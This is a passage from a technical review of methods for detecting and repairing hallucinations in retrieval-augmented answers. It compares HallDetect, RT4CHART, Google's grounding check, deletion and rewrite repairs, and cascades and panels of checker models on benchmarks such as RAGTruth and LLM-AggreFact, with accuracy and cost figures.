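*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial checker that abstains when it lacks the evidence to decide. A language model fills in the typed fields, a program discards any quotation that does not appear in the source, and fixed rules give the verdict. On one set of answers by financial agents, the checker reached a verdict on 81 percent. Of the answers it accepted, 77 percent were correct, compared with 56 percent for an LLM judge. The advantage was smaller on two datasets where the evidence was only a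 passage and a table, which is closer to what most retrieval-augmented systems have.

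## HallDetect and RT4CHART, which extract claims and test each for entailment

An entailment model can judge a sentence such as "Staff need a manager's approval", which contains nothing for fixed rules to compare. HallDetect (August 2026) and RT4CHART (March 2026) split an answer into claims, as FActScore does, and use a model to test each claim against the source text. They also record which part of the source each verdict is based on, so a reviewer knows where to check it. Neither method depends on the generator's citations.

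### HallDetect's claims and chunks

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which is designed to run on one consumer graphics card. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, extracts the claims, and an NLI model with 435 million parameters tests each one for entailment.

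The prompt requires the extractor to copy each claim "exactly as it is written in the answer", even if it looks wrong. Without this instruction, the extractor might correct an answer that puts the Seine in Lyon, and the claim would pass the check even though the user still sees the error. However, copying claims word for word can separate pronouns from the names they refer to. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this the pipeline's main bottleneck because it leads to false contradictions.

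HallDetect's extractor lists at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. The ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore study contained about 35 facts each, so HallDetect could leave much of an answer that long unchecked.

The program next divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, which makes at most 31 chunks. Small chunks make a single contradicting sentence easier to detect, and large chunks keep together facts that jointly support a claim. Because the number of chunks is capped, their size grows with the source. The smallest chunk is one sentence in a 16-sentence article but 20 sentences in a 320-sentence context. The program also truncates any chunk that is too long for the NLI model, so the chunk meant to hold the whole source may hold only its beginning.

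The NLI model compares each claim with every chunk, and the program computes

score(claim) = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

The two values can come from different chunks. In the researchers' example, an eight-sentence article describes a city's new transit plan, which the mayor praised and a council member named Hsu voted against. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Claim in the answer | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
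|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million for light rail | 0.93, sentence on funding | 0.04, Hsu's vote | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18, Hsu's vote | 0.86, the mayor's praise | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06, a two-sentence chunk | 0.21, sentence on bus routes | −0.15 |

A reviewer who reads the sentence about the mayor can immediately see why the second claim failed. The record is less helpful for the parking claim, because its strongest "contradiction" is an unrelated sentence about buses.

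### One score for the whole answer

HallDetect combines the claim scores with a geometric mean:

hallucination score = 1 − (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If three claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product is 0.072 and its cube root is about 0.42. The hallucination score is therefore about 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program flags the answer. An ordinary average of the three scores would be 0.6, giving a hallucination score of 0.4, and the answer would pass.

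If any claim scores zero or less, the program sets the mean to 0 and the hallucination score to 1. This would happen if the third claim scored −0.1 instead of 0.1, or if one claim were contradicted and nine others had perfect scores.

The formula is less reliable for additions that the source never mentions. The source gives little support for such a claim and little evidence against it, so the claim's score is close to zero and could be positive or negative. Suppose an answer has nine claims at 0.9 and one unsupported addition at 0.04. Its hallucination score is 0.34, and it passes. If the addition scored −0.01 instead, the hallucination score would be 1. An operator can avoid this by setting a threshold for each claim as well as for the whole answer.

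### Results on four benchmarks

Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect with several methods that take less compute. One applies the same NLI model to the whole source and answer at once. Another, SelfCheck, has a language model write five alternative summaries and measures how far the answer's embedding is from the embeddings of those summaries. The table gives F1 for finding hallucinated answers, along with the model that extracted the claims or wrote the alternative summaries.

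| Benchmark | HallDetect, Mistral | HallDetect, Llama | HallDetect, Gemma | SelfCheck, Mistral | NLI on whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, news summaries | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.638 |
| TofuEval, dialogue summaries | 0.362 | 0.346 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.286 |
| FalseSum, summaries with altered facts | 0.724 | 0.678 | 0.731 | 0.699 | 0.465 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical questions | 0.455 | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.429 |

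The HallDetect paper claims an advantage on the first three benchmarks but not on PubMedQA, where simply comparing the embeddings of source and answer scored 0.603, far above HallDetect with Mistral.

The HallDetect paper also presents the method as stable when the language model changes. That holds for the news summaries, where the F1 of an LLM judge that reasoned step by step varied more, from 0.321 to 0.589. On PubMedQA, however, HallDetect's F1 ranged from 0.455 to 0.672, so the choice of extractor can matter a great deal.

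HallDetect raises many false alarms. With Llama, it caught every hallucinated news summary, but 42 percent of its flags were wrong. With Mistral, 78 percent of its flags on the dialogue summaries were wrong.

The study did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, a trained checker of similar size that needs no claim extraction. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this comparison the most important next experiment, and until someone runs it there is little reason to choose HallDetect over MiniCheck on accuracy. The whole-text baseline uses neither separate claims nor chunks, so the results do not show which of them helped. The benchmarks label only whole answers, so they can't show how often the recorded evidence is the right evidence.

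HallDetect's cost depends mainly on the number of claims.

| Method | Language model runs | What the language model reads | Runs of a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on whole text | 0 | Nothing | 1 |
| Step-by-step LLM judge | 1 | Source and answer | 0 |
| SelfCheck | 5 | Source | 5 |
| HallDetect | 1 | Answer only | Up to 31 per claim |

An answer with ten claims needs up to 310 NLI runs. Each run takes little compute because the NLI model has about 5 percent as many parameters as the extractor and generates no text. But the researchers didn't measure time or energy, and they acknowledge that one call to a language model with the full source might take less compute.

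### RT4CHART's two readings of the context

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge instead of a small NLI model. The "RT" stands for retromorphic testing, which tests software by mapping a program's output back to its input and checking that the two agree. The checker works in four steps. By default, GPT-4o mini does the splitting and judging in steps 1 to 3, and step 4 is a fixed rule.

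1. A language model turns each sentence of the answer into self-contained claims. It doesn't see the context, so it cannot adjust the claims to fit.
2. The judge compares each claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless, which corresponds to neutral in NLI. A contradiction in any window outweighs support in another. Without a contradiction, support in one window is enough.
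3. The judge reads the full context and decides again. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that window as a hint, but the judge has to extract its evidence afresh.
4. One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to flag the answer.

The paper illustrates this with four sentences about a software subscription: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension; (2) only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity; (3) the trial lasts 14 days; and (4) eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The table uses two-sentence windows to keep the example small.

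| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | After full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted |
| Verification is unnecessary | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Baseless | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once by 7 days | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Entailed |
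| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |

The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4. No window contains all three, so only the full reading can support it. The email claim stays baseless, and the program returns no evidence for it.

### Hallucinations missing from RAGTruth's labels

Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on RAGTruth, but found that RAGTruth's human annotators had missed many hallucinations. The company Blue Guardrails had earlier re-annotated 408 answers to create RAGTruth++, which increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

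The researchers re-annotated the test set more broadly, covering 2,675 answers. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 of them. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these independently and settled their differences by discussion. The resulting dataset, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original. The reviewers found at least one hallucination in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none.

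About 39 percent of the 3,540 newly marked passages generalise beyond the source, and 25 percent contain an error of number or logic. In one such error, the source reports an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another 18 percent present an inference as a fact, for example by turning a lawyer's conditional reasoning into a firm conclusion. In 8 percent, the model's training seems to have overridden the source text, as when a plaintiff named Joe Doe became John Doe.

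The new labels have weaknesses too. A language model chose which answers to review, and the reviewers had built one of the detectors being tested. They also checked 70 answers on which the model had agreed with the original labels, and found over 98 percent of those labels correct. The old labels were clearly too lenient, even if the new ones are somewhat too strict. RAGTruth supplies more than half of the claims in LLM-AggreFact, so some of the flags counted as false alarms on that benchmark are probably correct.

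### RT4CHART's results and cost

The comparison below includes LettuceDetect, a small trained model that marks unsupported words, and Vectara's HHEM. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini the context and answer in a single prompt and asked it to mark the hallucinations, but reported the results only for RAGTruth++.

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | Recall | F1 |
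|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 | – | – | – |

The paper emphasises an 83 percent improvement in F1 over HHEM on RAGTruth++. The single-prompt baseline is a more informative comparison because it also uses GPT-4o mini, and it comes within 0.05 of the full pipeline's F1. Most of the lead over HHEM therefore comes from using GPT-4o mini rather than from splitting and checking claims.

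The scores on RAGTruth-Enhance also look better than they are because about 59 percent of its answers are hallucinated. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.74, slightly higher than HHEM's. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, raised recall to 0.992 but lowered precision to 0.663, which means that RT4CHART flagged nearly nine answers in ten. On RAGTruth++, the same change raised F1 from 0.776 to 0.887.

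The pipeline helps much more with locating errors. Yu and colleagues measured the overlap between the characters each detector marked and those people marked. On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART had an F1 of 40.4 percent, compared with 23.5 for LettuceDetect and 8.1 for the single prompt. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART's F1 was 47.5 percent and LettuceDetect's was 41.9. RT4CHART's precision there was only 39.9 percent, probably because it often marks a whole sentence for one wrong word. LettuceDetect's precision was 72.7 percent, but it found half as much of the hallucinated text as RT4CHART.

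Even when RT4CHART correctly detected a contradiction, only 51 percent of the text it offered as refuting evidence matched what the annotators had selected, and it found 59 percent of the text they had selected. A reviewer should use the evidence as a starting point and read the sentences around it.

The second reading of the context raised F1 on RAGTruth++ from 0.740 to 0.776 but made no overall difference on RAGTruth-Enhance. Extracting claims sentence by sentence rather than from the whole answer at once also made little difference to F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance (0.844 versus 0.839). The sentence method found more hallucinations but raised more false alarms. It also records which sentence each claim came from, which whole-answer extraction cannot do. Window size had a larger effect, with windows of 15 sentences lowering F1 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

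Checking all 2,675 answers cost $27.93, or about one cent each. If every judgement is a separate call, checking an answer with three sentences and ten claims against a context of 100 sentences takes 73 calls: 3 to split the answer, 60 for the windows and 10 for the full readings. Yu and colleagues suggest running the checker as a routine audit after changes to a prompt, retriever or model. They found that it can miss a change in certainty, such as "may" becoming "will", and wrongly flag good answers when the passages conflict.

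### Google's check grounding service

Google sells a simpler check of this kind as part of Agent Search, its product for building company search engines. The product was called Vertex AI Search until April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes*. The customer sends an answer and a set of source texts. As Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* explains, the service returns a support score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the answer's claims that the sources support. It also cites the source text for each supported claim.

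The service treats each sentence as one claim and requires the sources to support all of it. In one example, the first sentence of an answer about the film *Titanic* correctly names the director, and the second gives the stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation because Pitt did not star in the film, although Winslet did. The answer's support score is 0.54. The service exempts sentences that contain nothing to check, such as "Here is what I found".

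An answer can have up to 4,096 tokens, which Google counts here as words and full stops. The customer can send up to 200 source texts of 10,000 characters each, and Google recommends many small texts over one large one. A citation threshold, 0.6 by default, controls how confident the service must be before it cites a text. Google says the service responds in under half a second, fast enough to check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

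The score for the whole answer is a poor filter for long answers. If 19 of 20 sentences have support, the score should be about 0.95, the same score Google's documentation shows for one fully supported answer. To catch the unsupported sentence, an operator should turn on the optional scores for individual claims.

Google Cloud's *Agent Search pricing* lists the check at $0.00075 per 1,000 "count", without defining the unit. If the unit is a character of the answer, checking a 1,000-character answer costs less than a tenth of a cent, about one fourteenth of RT4CHART's average cost. If it is a request, a million checks cost 75 cents. The documentation gives no accuracy figures, so a buyer has to test the service on labelled answers to judge whether it is worth the low price.

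### Citations assigned by the checker

The meals answer gives the €40 domestic limit with the wrong citation marker. Google's service would ignore that marker, find support in passage 2 and cite that passage. A checker's citations don't depend on the generator's, so readers can also verify sentences that the generator left uncited.

The checker's citations don't show what the generator used, because the checker looks for support only after the answer is complete. It would cite passage 1 for the €60 foreign limit even if the generator had written that figure from memory.

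A system that shows the checker's citations should also store the generator's original markers, so the operator can see how often the generator cites badly.

A checker can also cite the wrong text. In another of Google's *Titanic* examples, the citation for "It was released in 1997" points to a text about the ship's sinking in 1912, which doesn't mention 1997. The other source text gives the release date, so the claim is supported but the citation is wrong. This may be a documentation error rather than real output, but the fault is the same as the generator's wrong marker for the €40 limit.

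### Repairing a flagged answer

Once a checker flags a claim, the system can delete it, correct it or leave it with a warning. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways of handling flagged claims, using 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged. A program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and an LLM judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 went to repair.

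The researchers produced four versions of every answer. The first was the original. In the second, the program deleted the unsupported claims. In the third, it tried to replace each of those claims with a matching fragment of the source, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. In the fourth, a smaller Qwen model tried to rewrite each of those claims. If the rewrite failed, the program tried source text, then deleted the claim if that failed too. The program rejected any replacement that contained a name, date or number missing from the source.

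For example, one answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three LLM judges then looked for hallucinations in all the versions. The last three columns give the share of answers in which each judge found at least one.

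| Version | Text kept | Claims kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Source text | 74.8% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

With all three judges, the measured hallucination rate fell after every kind of repair, and fell most after deletion. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since deletion lowered the rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma. Qwen was also used to choose which claims to delete, so its figure is probably too high.

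The judges still found hallucinations in more than half of the answers after deletion, partly because they were very strict. Before any repair, Qwen found hallucinations in 74 percent of the flagged answers that RAGTruth's annotators had considered clean, and Gemma found them in 98 percent. Some of these verdicts are probably right, since Yu and colleagues showed that the annotators missed many hallucinations.

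Deletion removed about a third of the text, and much of that text may have been sound. Of the 2,584 flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, 1,549 (60 percent) overlapped no marked hallucination. The program edited 83.5 percent of the answers labeled clean. In that group, deletion removed a quarter of the text on average, and rewriting removed a tenth.

Text that remains after repair is not always useful. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual", and the program replaced this with a source sentence about problems with the menu. The replacement is faithful to the source and counts as kept text, but the answer no longer describes the ambiance. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which versions they preferred, so the study can't show which repair is best for readers.

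The repair should depend on the claim. Deleting the receipts sentence from the meals answer is reasonable because neither passage mentions receipts. But deleting the false 90-day deadline would leave the employee with no deadline, while replacing it with the source sentence would give the correct 30 days.

An operator can also reduce unnecessary edits by acting only on claims that the checker scores as very unlikely to be supported. In this study, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have avoided edits to 451 claims that the annotators had not marked as hallucinations, but it would also have missed 83 more of the hallucinations they had marked.

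## A cascade and a panel of checkers, with their costs and errors

An operator with several checkers can combine them in a cascade or a panel. In a cascade, a cheap checker checks every claim and passes those it labels with low confidence to an expensive checker. In a panel, several checkers check the same claim and a rule combines their verdicts. In September 2026, do Rosario and Atef tested a cascade on LLM-AggreFact, and that November Hobbs and Hinson tested a panel on the same benchmark.

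### Jev and GPT-6 Astra

The cascade starts with the decision model Jev and escalates to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that was limited to one-word answers. Do Rosario and Atef gave both models the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the benchmark's eleven datasets. Human annotators had labelled 297 of the claims supported and 198 unsupported. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification.

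| Checker | Balanced accuracy | False-verification rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.27 | 23.2% | $0.048 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.83 | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 74.11 | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Cascade | 74.10 | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The difference in balanced accuracy between Jev and Astra is too small to show that either is better. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims scored 0.8 points lower. Also, Astra's prompt, unlike Jev's, did not list a wrong name as a reason to reject a claim. Fixing this raised Astra's score from 73.06 to 73.83, enough to put it ahead of Jev.

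Jev falsely verified 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra 28, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Part of the difference comes from Astra being stricter in general, since it also rejected 79 of the 297 supported claims, compared with 54 for Jev.

Astra costs 187 times as much as Jev. Most systems pay text-generation prices for prose they don't need, according to do Rosario and Atef, but Astra's verdicts averaged only ten tokens. Comparing its costs at the two effort levels suggests that, per thousand claims, writing the verdicts cost about 50 cents and reading the input cost $8.43. An operator would therefore save far more by sending Astra fewer passages than by shortening its replies.

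At these list prices, checking an answer with ten claims costs about a twentieth of a cent with Jev, 3 cents with the cascade and 9 cents with Astra. Checking a million such answers would cost about $480, $29,000 and $89,000, respectively.

### Choosing the threshold by cross-fitting

Jev returns a probability *p* that the source supports the claim. The cascade turns it into a confidence:

confidence = the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

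A claim with a probability of 0.97 or 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97, so with a threshold of 0.80 the cascade keeps Jev's verdict. A claim with a probability of 0.60 goes to Astra. The researchers simulated the cascade using verdicts that both models had already given.

If they had chosen the threshold that scored best on all 495 claims and then reported that score, part of the result would have been luck. They used cross-fitting instead:

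1. Divide the claims at random into five groups.
2. Find the threshold that gives the best balanced accuracy on four of the groups.
3. Apply that threshold to the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn as the fifth, then score all 495 verdicts together.
5. Do all of this 200 times with different random groups and average the results.

Choosing the threshold on the full sample gave 75.82 at $1.62 per thousand claims, while cross-fitting gave 74.10 at $2.92. Using the full sample therefore overstated the result by 1.72 points and understated the cost by $1.30 per thousand claims. Do Rosario had published the full-sample figures in an earlier article, and the paper corrects them.

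Even with cross-fitting, 495 claims were too few to settle on a threshold. Of the 1,000 thresholds chosen, 669 were 0.80, which sends 17 percent of claims to Astra, and 253 were the highest one tested, which sends 65 percent. The average share sent to Astra, 30 percent, falls between these two very different settings.

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra, but it accepts more unsupported claims because it keeps Jev's verdict on most of them. It costs 61 times as much as Jev alone and improves balanced accuracy by 0.83 points, which could be due to chance. Its false-verification rate was 4 points lower than Jev's, but the evidence for this is borderline.

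Escalating claims at random did about as well. Sending a random 31 percent to Astra scored 73.36 and cost $2.81. That score is statistically indistinguishable from Astra's own, as a random mixture of verdicts from two equally accurate models should be about as accurate as either one. Escalating by confidence scored 0.65 to 2.51 points higher than random escalation at all six shares tested, but most of those gains could be due to chance.

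Jev's confidence only weakly predicts whether its verdict is right, with an AUC of 0.722. Its probability separates supported from unsupported claims with a higher AUC of 0.868. Jev reported a probability of exactly 0 or 1 on ten claims it got wrong. A perfect router, which escalated only Jev's mistakes, would score 82.91 at $1.60, so a better signal of when Jev is wrong could make a cascade much more useful.

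Jev's confidence may be more useful for deciding which claims to mark as verified. At the strictest setting tested, Jev gave a verdict on 35 percent of the claims, and 97.1 percent of those it approved were supported. A product could mark the approved claims as verified and leave the rest unmarked or send them to a person. The researchers did not cross-fit this setting, so the 97.1 percent figure may be somewhat optimistic.

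### A cascade of two cheap models

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found a cascade that outperformed the models in it. They tested five decision models and a frontier model, GPT-6 Sol, on several kinds of error, using 2,675 whole answers from RAGTruth for unsupported content. Three of the models had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors.

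| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 82.7 | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 |
| Jev | 82.5 | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 |

In the best cascade, the Decider checked every answer and passed the 20 to 30 percent on which its confidence was lowest to Jev. This cascade scored 84.6, about two points above the Decider or GPT-6 Sol alone, at less than 4 percent of Sol's cost. Cross-fitting the share of answers passed on lowered the score by at most half a point. But the researchers used the full sample to choose the models and their order, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

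This study had over five times as many items as the Jev and Astra study, so it could detect a gain of two points. The result also depends on the task. The same method brought no gain in detecting answers that contradict themselves and only 0.7 points in detecting answers that ignore instructions.

Majority voting by three decision models did worse on RAGTruth than the Decider alone. The third model, d1, scored only 75.8, and two weaker models can outvote the best one. The cascade calls another model only when the best one has low confidence.

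A frontier model's stated confidence may be no substitute for a decision model's probability. Across all the tasks, GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90 percent confidence in 88 percent of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69 percent of its errors. A cascade that started with Sol would therefore fail to escalate most of its mistakes.

### How much the errors overlap

An operator who wants fewer hallucinations to get through could accept a claim only if both Jev and Astra accept it. If their misses were independent, the share of unsupported claims that passed both would be

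0.232 × 0.141 = 0.033, or 3.3 percent

That is six or seven of the 198 unsupported claims. In Do Rosario and Atef's data, both models accepted 24 of them (12.1 percent), almost four times as many. The table compares this rule with three others, using counts derived from Do Rosario and Atef's results. Balanced accuracy in the table is calculated over all the claims pooled together rather than averaged over the datasets.

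| A claim passes if | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Pooled balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev accepts it | 46 (23.2%) | 54 (18.2%) | 79.3 |
| Astra accepts it | 28 (14.1%) | 79 (26.6%) | 79.6 |
| Both accept it | 24 (12.1%) | 91 (30.6%) | 78.6 |
| Either accepts it | 50 (25.3%) | 42 (14.1%) | 80.3 |

Requiring both Jev and Astra to accept a claim stops four more hallucinations than using Astra alone, but it also rejects twelve more supported claims, so the check is stricter without being more accurate. It would cost about $5.26 per thousand claims, because Astra needs to check only the claims that Jev accepts.

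The overlap also reduces the number of supported claims that are rejected. Requiring both models to accept a claim rejects 91 supported claims, but would reject about 119 if the models' wrong rejections were independent. Some of the overlap may come from faulty human labels, since two models that correctly judge a mislabeled claim are both counted as wrong.

Sending a person only the claims on which checkers disagree has a similar weakness. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies judges that assess claims without a source text and points out that disagreement cannot reveal a false claim that every judge accepts. A person reviewing the 75 claims on which Jev and Astra disagreed would find 26 that were unsupported, but would not see the 24 unsupported claims that both accepted.

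*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found even more overlap in errors when it tested Jev and three LLM judges on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had graded against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, 96.0 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. Adding one of these LLM judges to Jev in a cascade gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds tuned on the test data. The overlap may be smaller in RAG, because checking claims against a source is a different task from grading against criteria, and some of the criteria left room for disagreement.

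*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is closer to entailment checking. It tested panels of nine language models, mostly on NLI datasets, and estimated that each panel was worth only two or three independent votes. On one dataset the panel scored 77.7 percent, while its best member scored 84.2 percent. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

These studies all combine judges that do much the same job. None combines an entailment checker with citation checking or fact matching, so they cannot show how much the errors of the three methods overlap.

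### How GauntletScore combines three readers

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, the panel they tested, through their company Genstrata. The panel's three models, which they call readers, come from three different companies. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a frontier language model. Genstrata keeps the models' names, the prompts and the thresholds secret, but it has published the verdict on every test claim, so outsiders can check the score.

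The engine works in five stages.

1. A fast model decides what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
2. The engine puts each part of the claim to the readers as a typed question, which has a fixed set of permitted answers.
3. It stores every answer in a ledger, with the reader, the source and the strength of the evidence.
4. A fixed Bayesian rule combines the answers into a score.
5. A disagreement rule settles conflicts between the readers, and the engine gives a verdict such as "Confirmed" or "Probably true". In the benchmark, only "Confirmed" counted as supported.

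The Bayesian rule starts with even odds that the claim is supported, then updates them with each answer:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a reader's answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not. The real ratios are secret, but suppose Reader A's "yes" has a ratio of 6 and Reader B's has a ratio of 4. If the odds start even, multiplying them by both ratios gives 24 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. The engine caps each ratio so that one very confident answer can't decide the result alone. It also counts evidence from the same origin only once, and it treats a claim with several parts as supported only if every part is.

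The engine counts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it. If Reader A finds that the source contradicts the 90-day deadline in the meals answer and Reader B does not, Reader C must confirm the contradiction. This protects true claims from one reader's mistake, but a hallucination that only one reader detects can get through.

Readers A and B check every claim. The engine skips Reader C only when both classify the claim as supported with high confidence, which happened for 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims, or 20 percent. Those verdicts were right 98.7 percent of the time, whereas only 78 percent of all claims in the benchmark are supported. The 74 wrong verdicts were hallucinations that the engine approved without running Reader C.

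The cross-fitted cascade sent only 30 percent of the claims to Astra, but Reader C still had to read about 80 percent, so the saving over using a frontier model alone is probably small. The extra questions about parts of a claim could cancel it out. Buyers cannot check this from the published results because the company blacked out the spending figures in the run log.

The ledger makes the verdicts more transparent than a single score would, because it shows a reviewer which part of a claim failed, which reader rejected it and which passage that reader relied on. It does not show why a reader gave a particular answer.

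### The panel's scores against its own readers

The developers froze GauntletScore's engine, then ran it once on the full test set. Its balanced accuracy was 79.51, with a 95 percent interval from 78.47 to 80.53. That is about the same as the 79.45 scored by nimble-v4-max, the best single model on the leaderboard.

| Comparison | Claims | GauntletScore | Reader alone | Difference | 95% interval |
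|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 29,320 | 79.51 | 77.85 | +1.66 | 0.80 to 2.53 |
| Reader B | 29,320 | 79.51 | 77.34 | +2.17 | 1.29 to 3.06 |
| Reader C | 2,992 | 80.00 | 79.63 | +0.37 | −0.66 to 1.37 |

The panel clearly beat both decision models, but the comparison with Reader C is inconclusive. On the sample that all three readers judged, Reader C caught 79.5 percent of unsupported claims and kept 79.7 percent of supported ones, while the panel caught 77.5 percent and kept 82.5 percent, so a company could get about the same accuracy by using Reader C alone. The panel was slightly more lenient, as its rule about contradictions would suggest.

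The panel's biggest gain was on AggreFact-CNN, where systems check summaries of several sentences against full-length news articles. The panel scored 76.45, which was 9.3 points above Reader A and more than 6 above any other system on the leaderboard. It often found a single wrong detail by reading the summary one sentence at a time.

AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, of which the panel caught 33 and Reader A caught 21, but it provides about half of the panel's overall lead over Reader A because the benchmark weights all eleven datasets equally. Without it, the lead is 0.90 points, which is still unlikely to be chance. The panel's lead was also larger on long sources in general, at 2.7 points on documents of at least 800 words and 0.8 on those under 200.

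The panel did worse when a claim paraphrased its source heavily. On WiCE, which uses sentences from Wikipedia, it accepted 71 percent of supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88 percent. On the one-sentence news summaries in AggreFact-XSum, the panel accepted 65 percent and Reader A 77 percent. In a sample of the WiCE errors, most of the panel's own mistakes came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or insisting on a trivial detail. AI agents analysed that sample and nobody checked their work, but the explanation fits the acceptance rates. Splitting a claim into parts gives the panel more chances to find a real error, but also to reject a harmless difference in wording.

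### False alarms when most claims are supported

On RAGTruth, the dataset most like a company's RAG system, the panel catches more hallucinations than either decision model but also rejects more supported claims. The table applies the published rates to RAGTruth's 15,102 supported and 1,269 unsupported claims.

| Checker | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
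|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 1,152 | 117 | about 2,280 | 34% |
| Reader A | 1,001 | 268 | about 1,100 | 48% |
| Reader B | 1,057 | 212 | about 1,130 | 48% |

GauntletScore catches 151 more hallucinations than Reader A but raises about 1,180 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra hallucination caught. Compared with Reader B, it raises twelve more false alarms for each extra hallucination caught. Its balanced accuracy on this dataset is 87.8, compared with 85.8 for Reader A and 87.9 for Reader B. Some of the false alarms are probably real hallucinations that RAGTruth's labels miss.

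Hobbs and Hinson present the two-reader rule as a way to spare experts from false alarms, but it does so only compared with a stricter reader such as Reader C. The full engine still raises twice as many false alarms as either decision model on RAGTruth. Hobbs and Hinson do not report whether making Reader B less tolerant of doubtful claims would catch as many hallucinations with fewer false alarms.

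The share of flags that are right depends on how common hallucinations are:

share right = *h* × *c* ÷ [*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*]

Here *h* is the share of claims that are hallucinated, *c* is the share of hallucinations caught and *f* is the share of supported claims wrongly flagged. The results below would hold if the checkers kept their RAGTruth rates in other systems.

| Hallucinated share of claims | GauntletScore's flags that are right | Reader A's flags that are right |
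|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 18% |
| 8%, as in RAGTruth | 34% | 48% |
| 20% | 60% | 73% |

When the generator hallucinates less, a larger share of the same checker's flags are false alarms. If 2 percent of claims are hallucinated, a reviewer would have to read about nine of GauntletScore's flags to find one real error.

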